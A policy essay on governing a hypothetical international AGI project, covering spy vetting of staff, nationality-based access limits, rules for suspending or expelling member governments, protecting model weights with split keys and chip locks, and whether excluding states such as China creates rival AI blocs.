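The simplest arrangement would be for each government to clear its own citizens, as NATO members do. The wartime atomic project shows the risk of relying on another government's clearance, even an ally's. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and later joined its atomic research. The British security service had a report about his politics but discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazi authorities. He was already a Soviet agent when Britain sent him to America in 1943, and American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe. From Los Alamos he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and he confessed only in 1950.

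Britain made an honest mistake, but a rival government might clear its own agents on purpose. The Soviet Union chose which of its citizens would work at the UN and lent them for fixed terms. UN staff promise to take no instructions from governments, but the UN had no intelligence service to check whether they kept that promise. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported an estimate that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers.

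The opposite arrangement, in which each member vets everyone, would give every government a veto over hiring. China could reject all Uyghur and Taiwanese applicants, and the United States could reject every graduate of a leading Chinese university. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a partial solution for its nuclear inspectors. A state may refuse a proposed inspector, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter can go to the agency's board. An AGI project could let each member object to a few applicants a year without giving reasons and require evidence for any further objections.

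A joint office could do the rest of the vetting. It would choose among several nominees from each government and also accept direct applications. Its investigators would come from countries that neither rival distrusted much. They could verify a degree from Zurich fairly easily, but for an applicant who had spent her life in China, they would depend on records that the Chinese government controlled. No arrangement would therefore make the checks equally good for everyone.

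The vetting office's files would be a target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records covering 21.5 million people, and officials blamed China. Such records can list debts, relatives abroad and past drug use. A hostile government could use similar records on an AGI project's staff to work out whom to threaten and how. The office should therefore keep its conclusions and delete most of the details behind them.

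### Twenty agents among 2,000 staff

Even a good screen would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a project has 2,000 staff, of whom 20 are agents, and a screen catches 80% of agents but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would catch 16 agents and miss four, and it would also flag 99 of the 1,980 other employees. Only about 14% of the 115 people flagged would be agents.

Dismissing everyone flagged would therefore mean dismissing about six innocent people for each agent. The project could instead treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Suppose investigators identified 90% of the agents flagged and wrongly found against 5% of the innocent people flagged. The project would then dismiss about 14 agents and five innocent people. But about six agents would remain, more than if everyone flagged were dismissed, because the investigators would clear some whom the screen had caught.

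If each of 20 agents has an independent 80% chance of being caught, the chance of catching them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. For a 50% chance of catching them all, the screen would need about a 97% chance of catching each one. So if one person alone can copy the weights, improving the screen is a poor way to protect them.

Reducing access works much better. If only 100 of the staff could reach the weights, and agents were no more common among them than elsewhere, the group would contain one agent on average before screening and 0.2 afterwards. Agents would try to get those jobs, so the real figure would be higher. The project could also require two people to approve any copying. Four of the 1,885 people who passed screening would be agents, so the chance that two picked at random were both agents would be about one in 300,000. The two approvers should come from rival states, to prevent agents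 of one government from arranging to work together.

The 80% figure may also be generous. Nobody can measure a screen's accuracy against real spies, because the ones who pass are not recorded as spies. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie detectors, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also have flagged almost 1,600 innocent people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

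### Limits by nationality

The United States increasingly excludes whole groups rather than judging individuals, though the rules differ between agencies. Since April 2025, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of nuclear weapons facilities. It exempts U.S. permanent residents and people involved in international nuclear inspections, and the energy secretary can admit others after certifying to Congress that this serves national security.

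The Energy Department's other laboratories still admit Chinese researchers, with extra review for restricted technologies. The GATE Act, a proposed bill, would bar citizens of the same four countries and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories unless they received a waiver, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, who backs the bill, counted about 1,300 Chinese nationals on long research assignments at the laboratories in fiscal year 2025 and 2,100 formally employed there. These people might be able to take secrets, but the figures don't measure how many did.

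NASA went further in September 2025, when it shut out Chinese citizens on US visas, who had been able to work there as contractors or students. They lost access to its buildings, video meetings and supercomputers, as Freedman and Wattles reported in *Trump admin escalates space race with China*. Sources inside NASA said the ban affected hundreds of people and disrupted research, while a spokesperson put the number at fewer than 100. Separately, the Wolf Amendment of 2011 bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned entities. Congress renewed it in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

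In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, moved to ban projects with restricted institutions and their employees, which it had previously judged case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). CERN also based its restrictions on employer when it ended cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024 but let Russian scientists employed elsewhere stay. It hires its own staff mainly from member states, but researchers of more than 100 nationalities use its facilities. CERN can be this open because its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but an AGI project could not publish its weights so freely.

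The case for considering nationality is that governments have more power over some people than others. China can more easily threaten a researcher whose parents live in Shanghai than one whose whole family lives in Denmark. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 400 of the 2,000 staff come from one rival state and that 15 of the 20 agents are among them. Someone in this group is 12 times as likely to be an agent as anyone else on the staff, but more than 96% of the group are not agents.

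| Policy | Agents removed | Innocent people removed | Agents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everyone the screen flags | 16 | 99 | 4 |
| Investigate those flagged, then dismiss | About 14 | About 5 | About 6 |
| Exclude all 400 people from the rival state | 15 | 385 | 5 |

With these numbers, the ban would remove fewer agents than the screen but almost four times as many innocent people. The ban would compare better with a less accurate screen, but it would still miss every agent of another nationality. Besides Fuchs, the known Soviet spies at Los Alamos included Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, all born in the United States.

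The loss of talent would be especially large in AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a policy could drive them away even if it didn't formally exclude them.

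There is some evidence that this happened under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, of whom 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so these shares could be too high.

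A programme aimed at China would probably find more suspects with Chinese connections, so the charging figures alone do not prove profiling. But the low conviction rate suggests that prosecutors often acted on weak evidence. In April 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

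A fairer rule would be to ask every employee the same questions about relatives, property and obligations in countries that coerce people. More Chinese staff than Danish staff would have their access limited, but each person could dispute the reasons, or sometimes remove them by moving a parent abroad. The rule would also cover an American with a brother in a Chinese prison, whom a ban on Chinese citizens would miss.

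A project that gave China a vote could hardly exclude Chinese staff, because China would then be paying for work that its own scientists could not see or check. The Energy Department's order already exempts information that a formal international project produces and agrees to share among its participants. Access to buildings would be harder to arrange. If the United States put the project in a restricted part of a weapons laboratory, every Chinese researcher without American permanent residence would need a waiver from the energy secretary.

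## Suspending or expelling a member

Disciplining a member government is different from dismissing an employee who leaks secrets, because the government is one of the project's owners. If it breaks the rules, the other members could suspend some or all of its rights for a time or expel it permanently. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, a 2026 article by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, notes that permanent expulsions have happened only a handful of times.

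Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on suspension, expulsion or withdrawal. It lets members reject an applicant and decide whether an outsider is in good standing. It also makes enforcement of the project's agreements a major decision, which a lawyer could stretch to cover suspension. Organisations sometimes exclude states without an explicit rule, and *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) examines whether it was lawful to exclude Russia this way after the invasion of Ukraine. But a government about to lose access to AGI would contest any power that the treaty left unclear, so the members should write a clause in advance.

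### Choosing a trigger

A coup is the easiest trigger to define because it happens on a known date. The African Union bars governments that seize power unconstitutionally from its activities, and it can suspend them within days. *When States Misbehave* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists Mauritania's suspensions in August 2005, one day after a coup, and in August 2008, three days after another. But the union applies the rule selectively. When Chad's president died in April 2021, a military council led by his son took over, but the union did not suspend Chad, whose army was important in the fight against jihadists.

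An automatic rule would remove that discretion but could punish the wrong people. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Parliament overturned it within hours, the constitutional court removed him the following April, and V-Dem recorded a significant improvement in the country's democracy for 2025. An automatic rule could have suspended South Korea, one of MacAskill's nine founders, while its own institutions were dealing with the problem. A safer rule would freeze the member's most sensitive access for a week or two and then require a vote.

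When a member's democracy declines gradually, there is no obvious date on which to suspend it. Hungary's score on a 100-point scale fell by 28 points in 20 years, according to Freedom House's *After 20 years global decline these basic freedoms have been hit hardest*. The average drop was 1.4 points a year, too little to look like an emergency. A rigged election is easier to date, but the accused government can usually find friendly observers to endorse the result, so members would have to agree in advance whose observers to believe.

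Any clause triggered by democratic decline would also constrain some members much more than others. China is already near the bottom of V-Dem's democracy scale and could hardly fall further, so if the project admitted China, the clause would in practice apply only to the democracies.

A rule for suspending or expelling members over aggression against another country would apply to every kind of government, but members would often disagree about what counts as aggression. The United States, Britain and Australia, three of the founding members in MacAskill's proposal, sent troops to invade Iraq in 2003 and maintained that the war was legal.

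The best main trigger for suspension or expulsion is a breach of the project's own rules, such as a secret training run or the theft of model weights. An authoritarian government could accept such a clause when it joined, and members would not have to agree on what democracy is. The technical panel that judges test results could also establish the facts of a breach, and the board would then decide the penalty. The project would need a separate group of outside experts to judge coups and elections, since engineers have no special ability to do so.

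### Majorities, abstentions and the accused's vote

The table compares five votes on excluding or sanctioning a state or institution.

| Case | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Council of Europe | Parliamentary assembly, 15 March 2022: 216 to 0, with 3 abstentions | Member governments ended Russia's membership the next day |
| Russia, UN Human Rights Council | UN General Assembly, 7 April 2022: 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions | Suspension, after which Russia announced that it was leaving |
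| Russia, CERN | CERN Council, 15 December 2023: undisclosed, with six reported abstentions | Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024 |
| Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, CERN | CERN Council, June 2024: a reported 13 of 23 members for ending cooperation | Cooperation continued |
| Hungary, European Union | European Parliament, 12 September 2018: 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions | Governments held hearings for years without voting on sanctions |

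Two of these results depended on whether abstentions counted. Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council required two-thirds of the countries voting for or against. The motion got 79%, but it would have got 53% and failed if abstentions had counted. The motion against Hungary also needed two-thirds, and it got 69% without abstentions but only 65% with them. Hungary argued at the EU's Court of Justice that abstentions should count, but the court ruled in 2021 that they did not. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a powerful partner, so an AGI project that counted abstentions would rarely suspend an important member.

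CERN's votes show that it matters whether an agreement continues or lapses by default. CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice (CERN, 2023). The Joint Institute, near Moscow, has its own agreement with CERN. It is formally an international organisation, but nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia, according to public records cited in Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republished an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 members, a majority, voted to end that agreement, but ending it required two-thirds. If renewal had required a majority instead, those 13 votes would have ended the agreement. An AGI project could make access to its most sensitive work expire every few months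 unless a majority votes to renew it.

The EU's rule is the hardest to satisfy. Under Article 7 of its treaty, the other governments must unanimously find that a member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. A qualified majority can then suspend some of the member's rights, such as voting. The accused member has no vote on the finding, but any one of the other governments can block it. Poland's government, which faced an Article 7 procedure of its own, promised to block any finding against Hungary. *International organizations enablers or impediments for authoritarian international law* adds that Hungary used the EU's inefficiency to its advantage.

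A member facing suspension may find it easier to find allies among the other members. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) reports that, because of democratic backsliding in Europe and Latin America, some organisations no longer have only democratic members. The EU had more success withholding a member's money than suspending its vote. In December 2022 its governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding under a separate rule that needed only a qualified majority. An AGI project could likewise make it easier to withhold a member's profits than to remove its vote.

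It mattered little in the General Assembly whether Russia could vote on its own suspension, because it had one vote out of 193, but the same question would matter far more in Forethought's plan. If China had bought 23% of the equity and could not vote on its own suspension, the United States would hold just over two-thirds of the remaining votes and could suspend China without any other member's support. Requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree would at least force the United States to persuade five allies. Neither rule works in a laboratory with two equal owners. The accused owner will always block its suspension if it can vote, and the other owner can expel it at will if it can't. As equal owners, the United States and China would do better to agree in advance how to divide the laboratory if they separated.

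### Why most suspended members return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 101 suspensions from formal international organisations between 1939 and 2022, according to Good Authority. That is little more than one a year across 534 organisations. Almost 70% followed a coup, serious election irregularities or a large decline in democracy or human rights. Suspensions peaked in 2013 and then became less common.

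Almost 80% of suspended states later return, compared with half of those that withdraw voluntarily. The higher return rate is weak evidence that suspension works, because organisations sometimes readmit a government that has not met all their conditions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that exit alone rarely leads to deep change. The African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013, after General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed the elected president. It readmitted Egypt the following June, after Sisi had won the presidency, despite its policy that coup leaders should not stand for election.

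Organisations made up mostly of autocracies suspend members too. The Arab League suspended Libya and Syria in 2011 for violence against peaceful protesters (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). But it readmitted Syria in 2023 while Bashar al-Assad, who had ordered the crackdown, was still in power.

A rich member can also make its suspension expensive. The Council of Europe's assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017. Two years later the assembly voted 118 to 62 to open the way for the delegation's return, though Russia still held Crimea. An AGI project could reduce this pressure by collecting several years of contributions in advance.

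Some governments leave an organisation before it can punish them, or soon afterwards. Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe the day before the Council ended its membership. Greece's military rulers had done much the same in 1969. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes how Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS and formed their own alliance after African organisations suspended them for coups. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year between notice and departure, which leaves time to negotiate but, in an AGI project, would also leave time to copy files. A member's access to sensitive material should therefore end on the day it gives notice, while inspections and limits on training continue until it has left.

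The same principle should apply to suspension. When the Council of Europe suspended Russia in February 2022, Russia lost its seats but remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and Russians could still take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. The Council then expelled Russia, after which the court could hear complaints only about events up to mid-September. An expelled member of an AGI project might similarly send the inspectors home, so the other members should usually try suspension first.

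Governments may fear leaving an international organisation less than one would expect. Companies that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it exits, and other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it. But *Exit from International Organizations* also reports that states withdrawing from economic organisations suffer limited material consequences on average, partly because governments with a lot to lose are more likely to stay. Losing access to AGI could do a member far more harm than leaving a trade body, unless it already had a copy.

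### When the other members need the offender

*The Limits of Expulsion* (2025) uses Russia's continued membership of major institutions to examine why organisations rarely expel states that openly defy their principles. Dependence is part of the reason. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries with more economic power, more oil or an alliance with a regional power are less likely to face suspension.

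The International Space Station is an extreme case of partners depending on each other. Russia's part of the station has the engines that usually keep it in orbit, while the American part supplies much of the electricity. Neither country could easily run the station alone, and in July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, their space agencies agreed to keep flying each other's crews. Russia also remained one of the seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Each member builds parts of the machine, and in November 2022 Russia shipped a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across. Replacing Russia's parts would have delayed the reactor further.

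CERN could manage without Russia more easily. Russia had only been an observer, so it had no vote. Physics Today reports that CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for the experiments, as well as equipment worth 50 million francs over a longer period. CERN's annual budget is more than a billion francs.

The members of an AGI project could therefore make a state easier or harder to suspend by choosing what it contributes. The Netherlands would be almost impossible to suspend, since no other country makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If China supplied only money, the other members could replace it with new investors. But a member that is easy to replace is also easy to expel unfairly, so China might insist on supplying something the project could not do without.

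### What an expelled member keeps

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion. CERN helped those who could not safely return, and about 90 found posts at European or American institutions that let them stay. Many of the rest went back to Russia with skills they had learned at CERN. According to Meduza, Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs Russia's leading nuclear research institute and is close to Vladimir Putin, called their return a "gift".

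The benefit to Russia was limited because it has no machine comparable to CERN's collider. An AI researcher expelled from a joint project could go home to a country with large data centres, whose government might already have the model. The table shows how much the other members could take back.

| What the member has | Can the others take it back? | What they could do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and profits | Yes, immediately | Hold part of the profits in a jointly controlled account |
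| API access | Yes, but not the answers or software it has already produced | Keep usage logs |
| A full copy of the weights | No | Never give one member a usable copy |
| Chips on its territory | Not without its cooperation, though they can stop new deliveries | Sell chips that need regular permission to run |
| Trained staff | No, but individuals may choose to stay | Offer permanent jobs and residence |
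| Knowledge of training methods | No | Divide the most sensitive work between teams |

Under Forethought's draft, the project owns the models and all other intellectual property, so an expelled state that ran a copied model would be infringing the project's rights. But if that state had nuclear weapons, suing it would achieve very little.

A copied model loses value as the project improves its own. If AI software became three times more efficient each year, a one-year-old copy would need three times as much computing power to do the same work. In Forethought's fast case, a copy would need about 2.6 times as much after only a month. This would protect the project only if the expelled state could not improve the copy itself. If the model could do AI research, the speed of improvement would depend heavily on how many chips that state had.

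CERN also had almost a year between its decision and the end of cooperation, which its teams used to transfer tasks and know-how from Russian institutes to others. An AGI project might have to cut off a member within hours, so it would need at least two teams from different countries that could run every essential system.

### Divided weights and kill switches

MacAskill's proposal divides the encrypted weights among the founders and includes shared kill switches, but the draft treaty has neither safeguard.

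Cryptographers have known how to do something like the first since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key. The project could encrypt the weights and divide the key into nine pieces, so that any six could rebuild it but five would reveal nothing. An expelled founder would leave with one piece, which is useless alone. It could still rebuild the key with five other founders willing to help, so the remaining founders should create a new set of pieces. The old pieces would become useless once four founders had destroyed theirs, as long as nobody had kept a copy.

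This protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Chips generally need the decrypted weights to run a model, and a training run changes the weights constantly. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so American soldiers could enter a data centre while the model was running and try to copy it from the machines. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but an attacker who controls the building has time to look for a way around the encryption.

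A kill switch could interrupt such an attack, but it would not recover weights that somebody had already copied. It also would not affect data centres outside the project, so the United States could run a stolen model on some of the many AI chips that American companies own. And soldiers might disconnect the switch.

A lock that stops chips from working unless they receive fresh permission would be harder to defeat. Suppose each chip needed a new code every day and six founders had to approve it. A government that seized a data centre would have at most a day before the chips stopped, unless it found a way round the lock. But any four founders could shut the project down by refusing to approve the code, and the United States might not accept that risk. The lock would be weakest against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and know best how to remove it.

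Together these measures would be strong protection against New Zealand or Germany, but much weaker protection against the United States, the country they are mainly meant to restrain. But if the United States seized the project, any six of the other founders could still decrypt the weights and run the model on the half of the project's computing power outside America, which would leave the United States with a rival.

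### If the United States became an autocracy

The member with most of the votes would be the hardest to suspend. American democracy is declining quickly enough for founders to plan for having to suspend the United States. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 0.18 in 2025 to 0.57 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62), ranking the country 51st of 179. Only 36 of the index's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger drop from the previous year.

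The largest US declines were in limits on the president, the rule of law, individual liberties and free expression. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. They also class Britain, another of MacAskill's founders, as newly moving towards autocracy.

Other ratings differ on how serious the American decline is. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares several, and notes that some academics criticise such ratings while others defend them. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, scores the United States 7.65 out of 10 and calls it a "flawed democracy". The Polity Project, an older index that no longer publishes annual updates, stated in January 2025 that the country was no longer a democracy. Freedom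 House still rates it Free. Whether the United States had already triggered a suspension clause would therefore depend on the rule chosen.

| Possible trigger | Had the United States met it by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy | Yes |
| Its V-Dem liberal democracy score falls by 0.1 in one year | Yes, it fell by 0.18 |
| V-Dem no longer classes it as any kind of democracy | No |
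| Freedom House no longer rates it Free | No |
| The Economist Intelligence Unit no longer calls it a full democracy | Yes, since 2016 |
| Polity no longer classes it as a democracy | Yes |

Ratings also lag behind events. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, and its 2026 report came out in March, so a takeover in January might not appear in the scores for 14 months. A falling score could reasonably start an inquiry, but if a president cancels an election, members should not wait for the score to fall.

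Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could veto its own suspension, even in a clear case. Barring it from that vote would leave 48% of the votes and lower the requirement to 32%. If China held 23%, the other founders and the countries in good standing would have only 25%, so they would need the support of China, a closed autocracy, to suspend the United States even if it had become an autocracy. China and the good-standing group, with 33%, could also suspend the United States against the wishes of all its allies.

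Counting governments instead of equity would avoid both problems. For example, six of the eight other founders could have the power to suspend the ninth. The United States would probably reject this, since MacAskill's plan gives it a majority to persuade it to join. It might accept a milder penalty: as long as the inquiry's findings stood, every decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. The United States would keep its veto but could no longer run the project alone.

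The United States could also leave. In January 2026 Donald Trump announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, six of them formal intergovernmental organisations. The draft treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, but that would hardly stop him, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave. They also find that an organisation is more likely to collapse after a founding member leaves. If the United States, as a founder, left this project, it would have most of the world's AI chips, and the other members would have to rely on their own data centres, their pieces of the key and their control of chipmaking equipment.

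The other founders would have the best chance of getting such protections at the beginning, while the United States still wanted their money, researchers and machines. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement that lets members delay the permanent one until five years after they build AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, an American government that controlled the system might not need anyone else's consent.

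## Whether exclusion creates a rival bloc

A government that never joins the project can build its own AGI, perhaps with help from other excluded states, though it cannot leave with the project's model weights as an expelled member might. Many arguments for admitting China depend on this danger. They assume four steps: the project excludes a state, that state's government comes to fear domination, it pools resources with others, and the resulting rival is faster or less careful than it would otherwise have been.

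Each step needs its own evidence, and weaker evidence can easily look like enough.

| Step | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The state wanted to join on terms the members could have offered | The state is not a member |
| Fear of domination | Private records or costly decisions that refer to the exclusion | Speeches, which leaders may make to win allies |
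| Pooled resources | Money, chips and researchers that grow faster than before the exclusion | A new organisation with a charter and a headquarters |
| A faster or less careful rival | Earlier deadlines or fewer safety tests after the exclusion | A rival that was already working quickly |

China already has its own AI programme, so a Chinese rival that appeared after an exclusion would be weak evidence that exclusion caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 95% chance of pursuing its own AGI if excluded and an 80% chance if it gets a seat. If China were excluded and then pursued its own AGI, the chance that exclusion was the cause would be less than one in six.

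### Rivals to earlier joint projects

At least four times, a major power that was outside a joint project, or pushed into a minor role in it, has built something similar. The table shows when each power began its own work.

| Joint project | Power outside it | What that power built | When its own work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1954 | Soviet Union | Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, Dubna, 1956 | It had an accelerator running at Dubna by 1949 |
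| Intelsat, 1964 | Soviet Union | Intersputnik, 1971 | It launched a communications satellite in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat |
| Galileo, which China joined in 2003 | China, after it lost its role in 2006 | BeiDou, global since 2020 | It approved BeiDou in 1994 |
| International Space Station, 1998 | China | Tiangong station, completed in 2022 | It approved a plan leading to a station in 1992 |

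The Soviet Union and ten allies founded the Dubna institute 18 months after CERN came into being, partly as an answer to it. But the institute took over two existing Soviet laboratories, so the Soviet Union would have had the accelerators anyway. CERN probably had more effect on who could use them, because it gave Moscow a reason to turn national laboratories into an international one. The two institutions soon began exchanging scientists.

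The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union. But votes depended on international telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union had so little that its vote would have been tiny. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik instead, with equal votes for all members. Forethought reports that Intersputnik stayed very small, while Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Before joining Intelsat, European governments had also considered threatening to build a rival, but they realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

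Some of these European countries did build a rival, though to American rockets rather than to Intelsat. France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie but had no rocket of their own to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially, because commercial use would have taken business from Intelsat. France had long wanted an independent rocket, and the American condition helped persuade its neighbours to pay for one. By the late 1980s their rocket, Ariane, was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites. This is the clearest case of a restriction speeding up a competitor, and it involved American allies that already belonged to Intelsat.

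China joined Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, in 2003 and promised €200 million. It lost its place in the programme's management at the end of 2006, when an EU agency took over from the body in which China had a seat. In April 2007 China launched the first satellite of BeiDou's second generation. A navigation satellite takes longer than four months to design and build, so China must have been working on it while still a partner. Losing its role may have made China more ambitious, and it finished a global system before Europe did. But Europe had never offered China the secure signal meant for governments, so the Chinese armed forces would have wanted BeiDou in any case.

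A country in good standing could use the AGI project's models through an API, but cheap access without control would probably not satisfy a state that could afford its own AGI. Anyone can use the American GPS signal for free, yet Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could still deny the signal to an enemy in wartime.

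China adopted its plan for a space station six years before the partners signed the agreement on the International Space Station, and 19 years before Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's work with China. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that his country hoped to take part in the international station. American opposition therefore closed off an alternative that China might have accepted. That opposition did not keep the technology from China, because Russia had sold China spacecraft designs in the 1990s.

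In all four cases, the outside power had begun work before the exclusion or at about the same time as the joint project. Exclusion may still have affected how much it spent and how fast it worked, which the dates cannot show. The list also leaves out excluded states that built nothing. Most countries outside CERN have never built a comparable accelerator, so exclusion seems to lead to a rival project mainly when the excluded state already wants to build one and is able to.

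### When an offer of inclusion failed

The United States offered the Soviet Union a place in a joint nuclear programme in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The Soviet Union disliked the order of the steps as much as the loss of its veto, because it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. It proposed banning the weapons first and settling the controls later. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

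Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Bernard Baruch presented the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. It might have kept building even if the terms had been better, but the United States never made an offer that would have tested this. China would face a similar choice under Forethought's plan, because it would have to accept limits on its training runs immediately while its rival ran the project.

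The Soviet bomb programme is better evidence that a rival in a hurry takes less care. In the rush to make plutonium, the Mayak plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, from which villagers drank. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also released radioactive material into the air and a river. Both governments took risks that they might have avoided with more time. But the United States had first been racing Germany, and neither that race nor the Soviet one began because a country had been excluded from a joint project.

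### The Shanghai and Washington groupings

AI diplomacy already has two competing groupings. One is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of that month (CCTV News (2026), *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily (2026), *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

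The other grouping is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Six of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have signed. The Netherlands takes part without having signed, Canada is an observer, and New Zealand is not involved.

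Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is building AGI. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and mostly concerns supply chains. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. A council of member states will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out.

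The two groupings also do not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. Of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC names, at least two dozen are autocracies, including China, Russia, Belarus and Laos, but Brazil, South Africa and Senegal are democracies. V-Dem classes at least five of Pax Silica's signatories as autocracies: Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The United States has thus chosen partners more for their chips, money and location than for being democracies, much as most AGI proposals would.

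Kazakhstan is the only country in both initiatives, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It joined both for practical reasons. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. It plans a data centre complex with 100,000 more processors, and its main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. China also supplies parts of its AI industry. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

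Washington has considered making such countries choose. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement, a separate declaration from June 2026, against "duplicative initiatives". According to The Next Web, the draft added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but named neither China nor WAICO. The department had not sent the letter by August and does not appear to have sent it since. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* says Kazakhstan is reportedly under pressure to choose, though this may refer to the same draft.

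China's premier proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO cannot have been a response to it. WAICO may instead be a response to the chip restrictions the United States introduced in 2022. At the founding conference, Xi Jinping argued that no single country should monopolise AI. He also presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government could say these things because it feared domination or simply because it wanted followers.

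American policy has given other countries better reasons to worry about depending on American AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which cut off every foreign user, as The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported. The following week, the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China's foreign minister invited all countries to join the organisation China was planning. China could also point to its open-weight models, which anyone can download and no foreign government can switch off.

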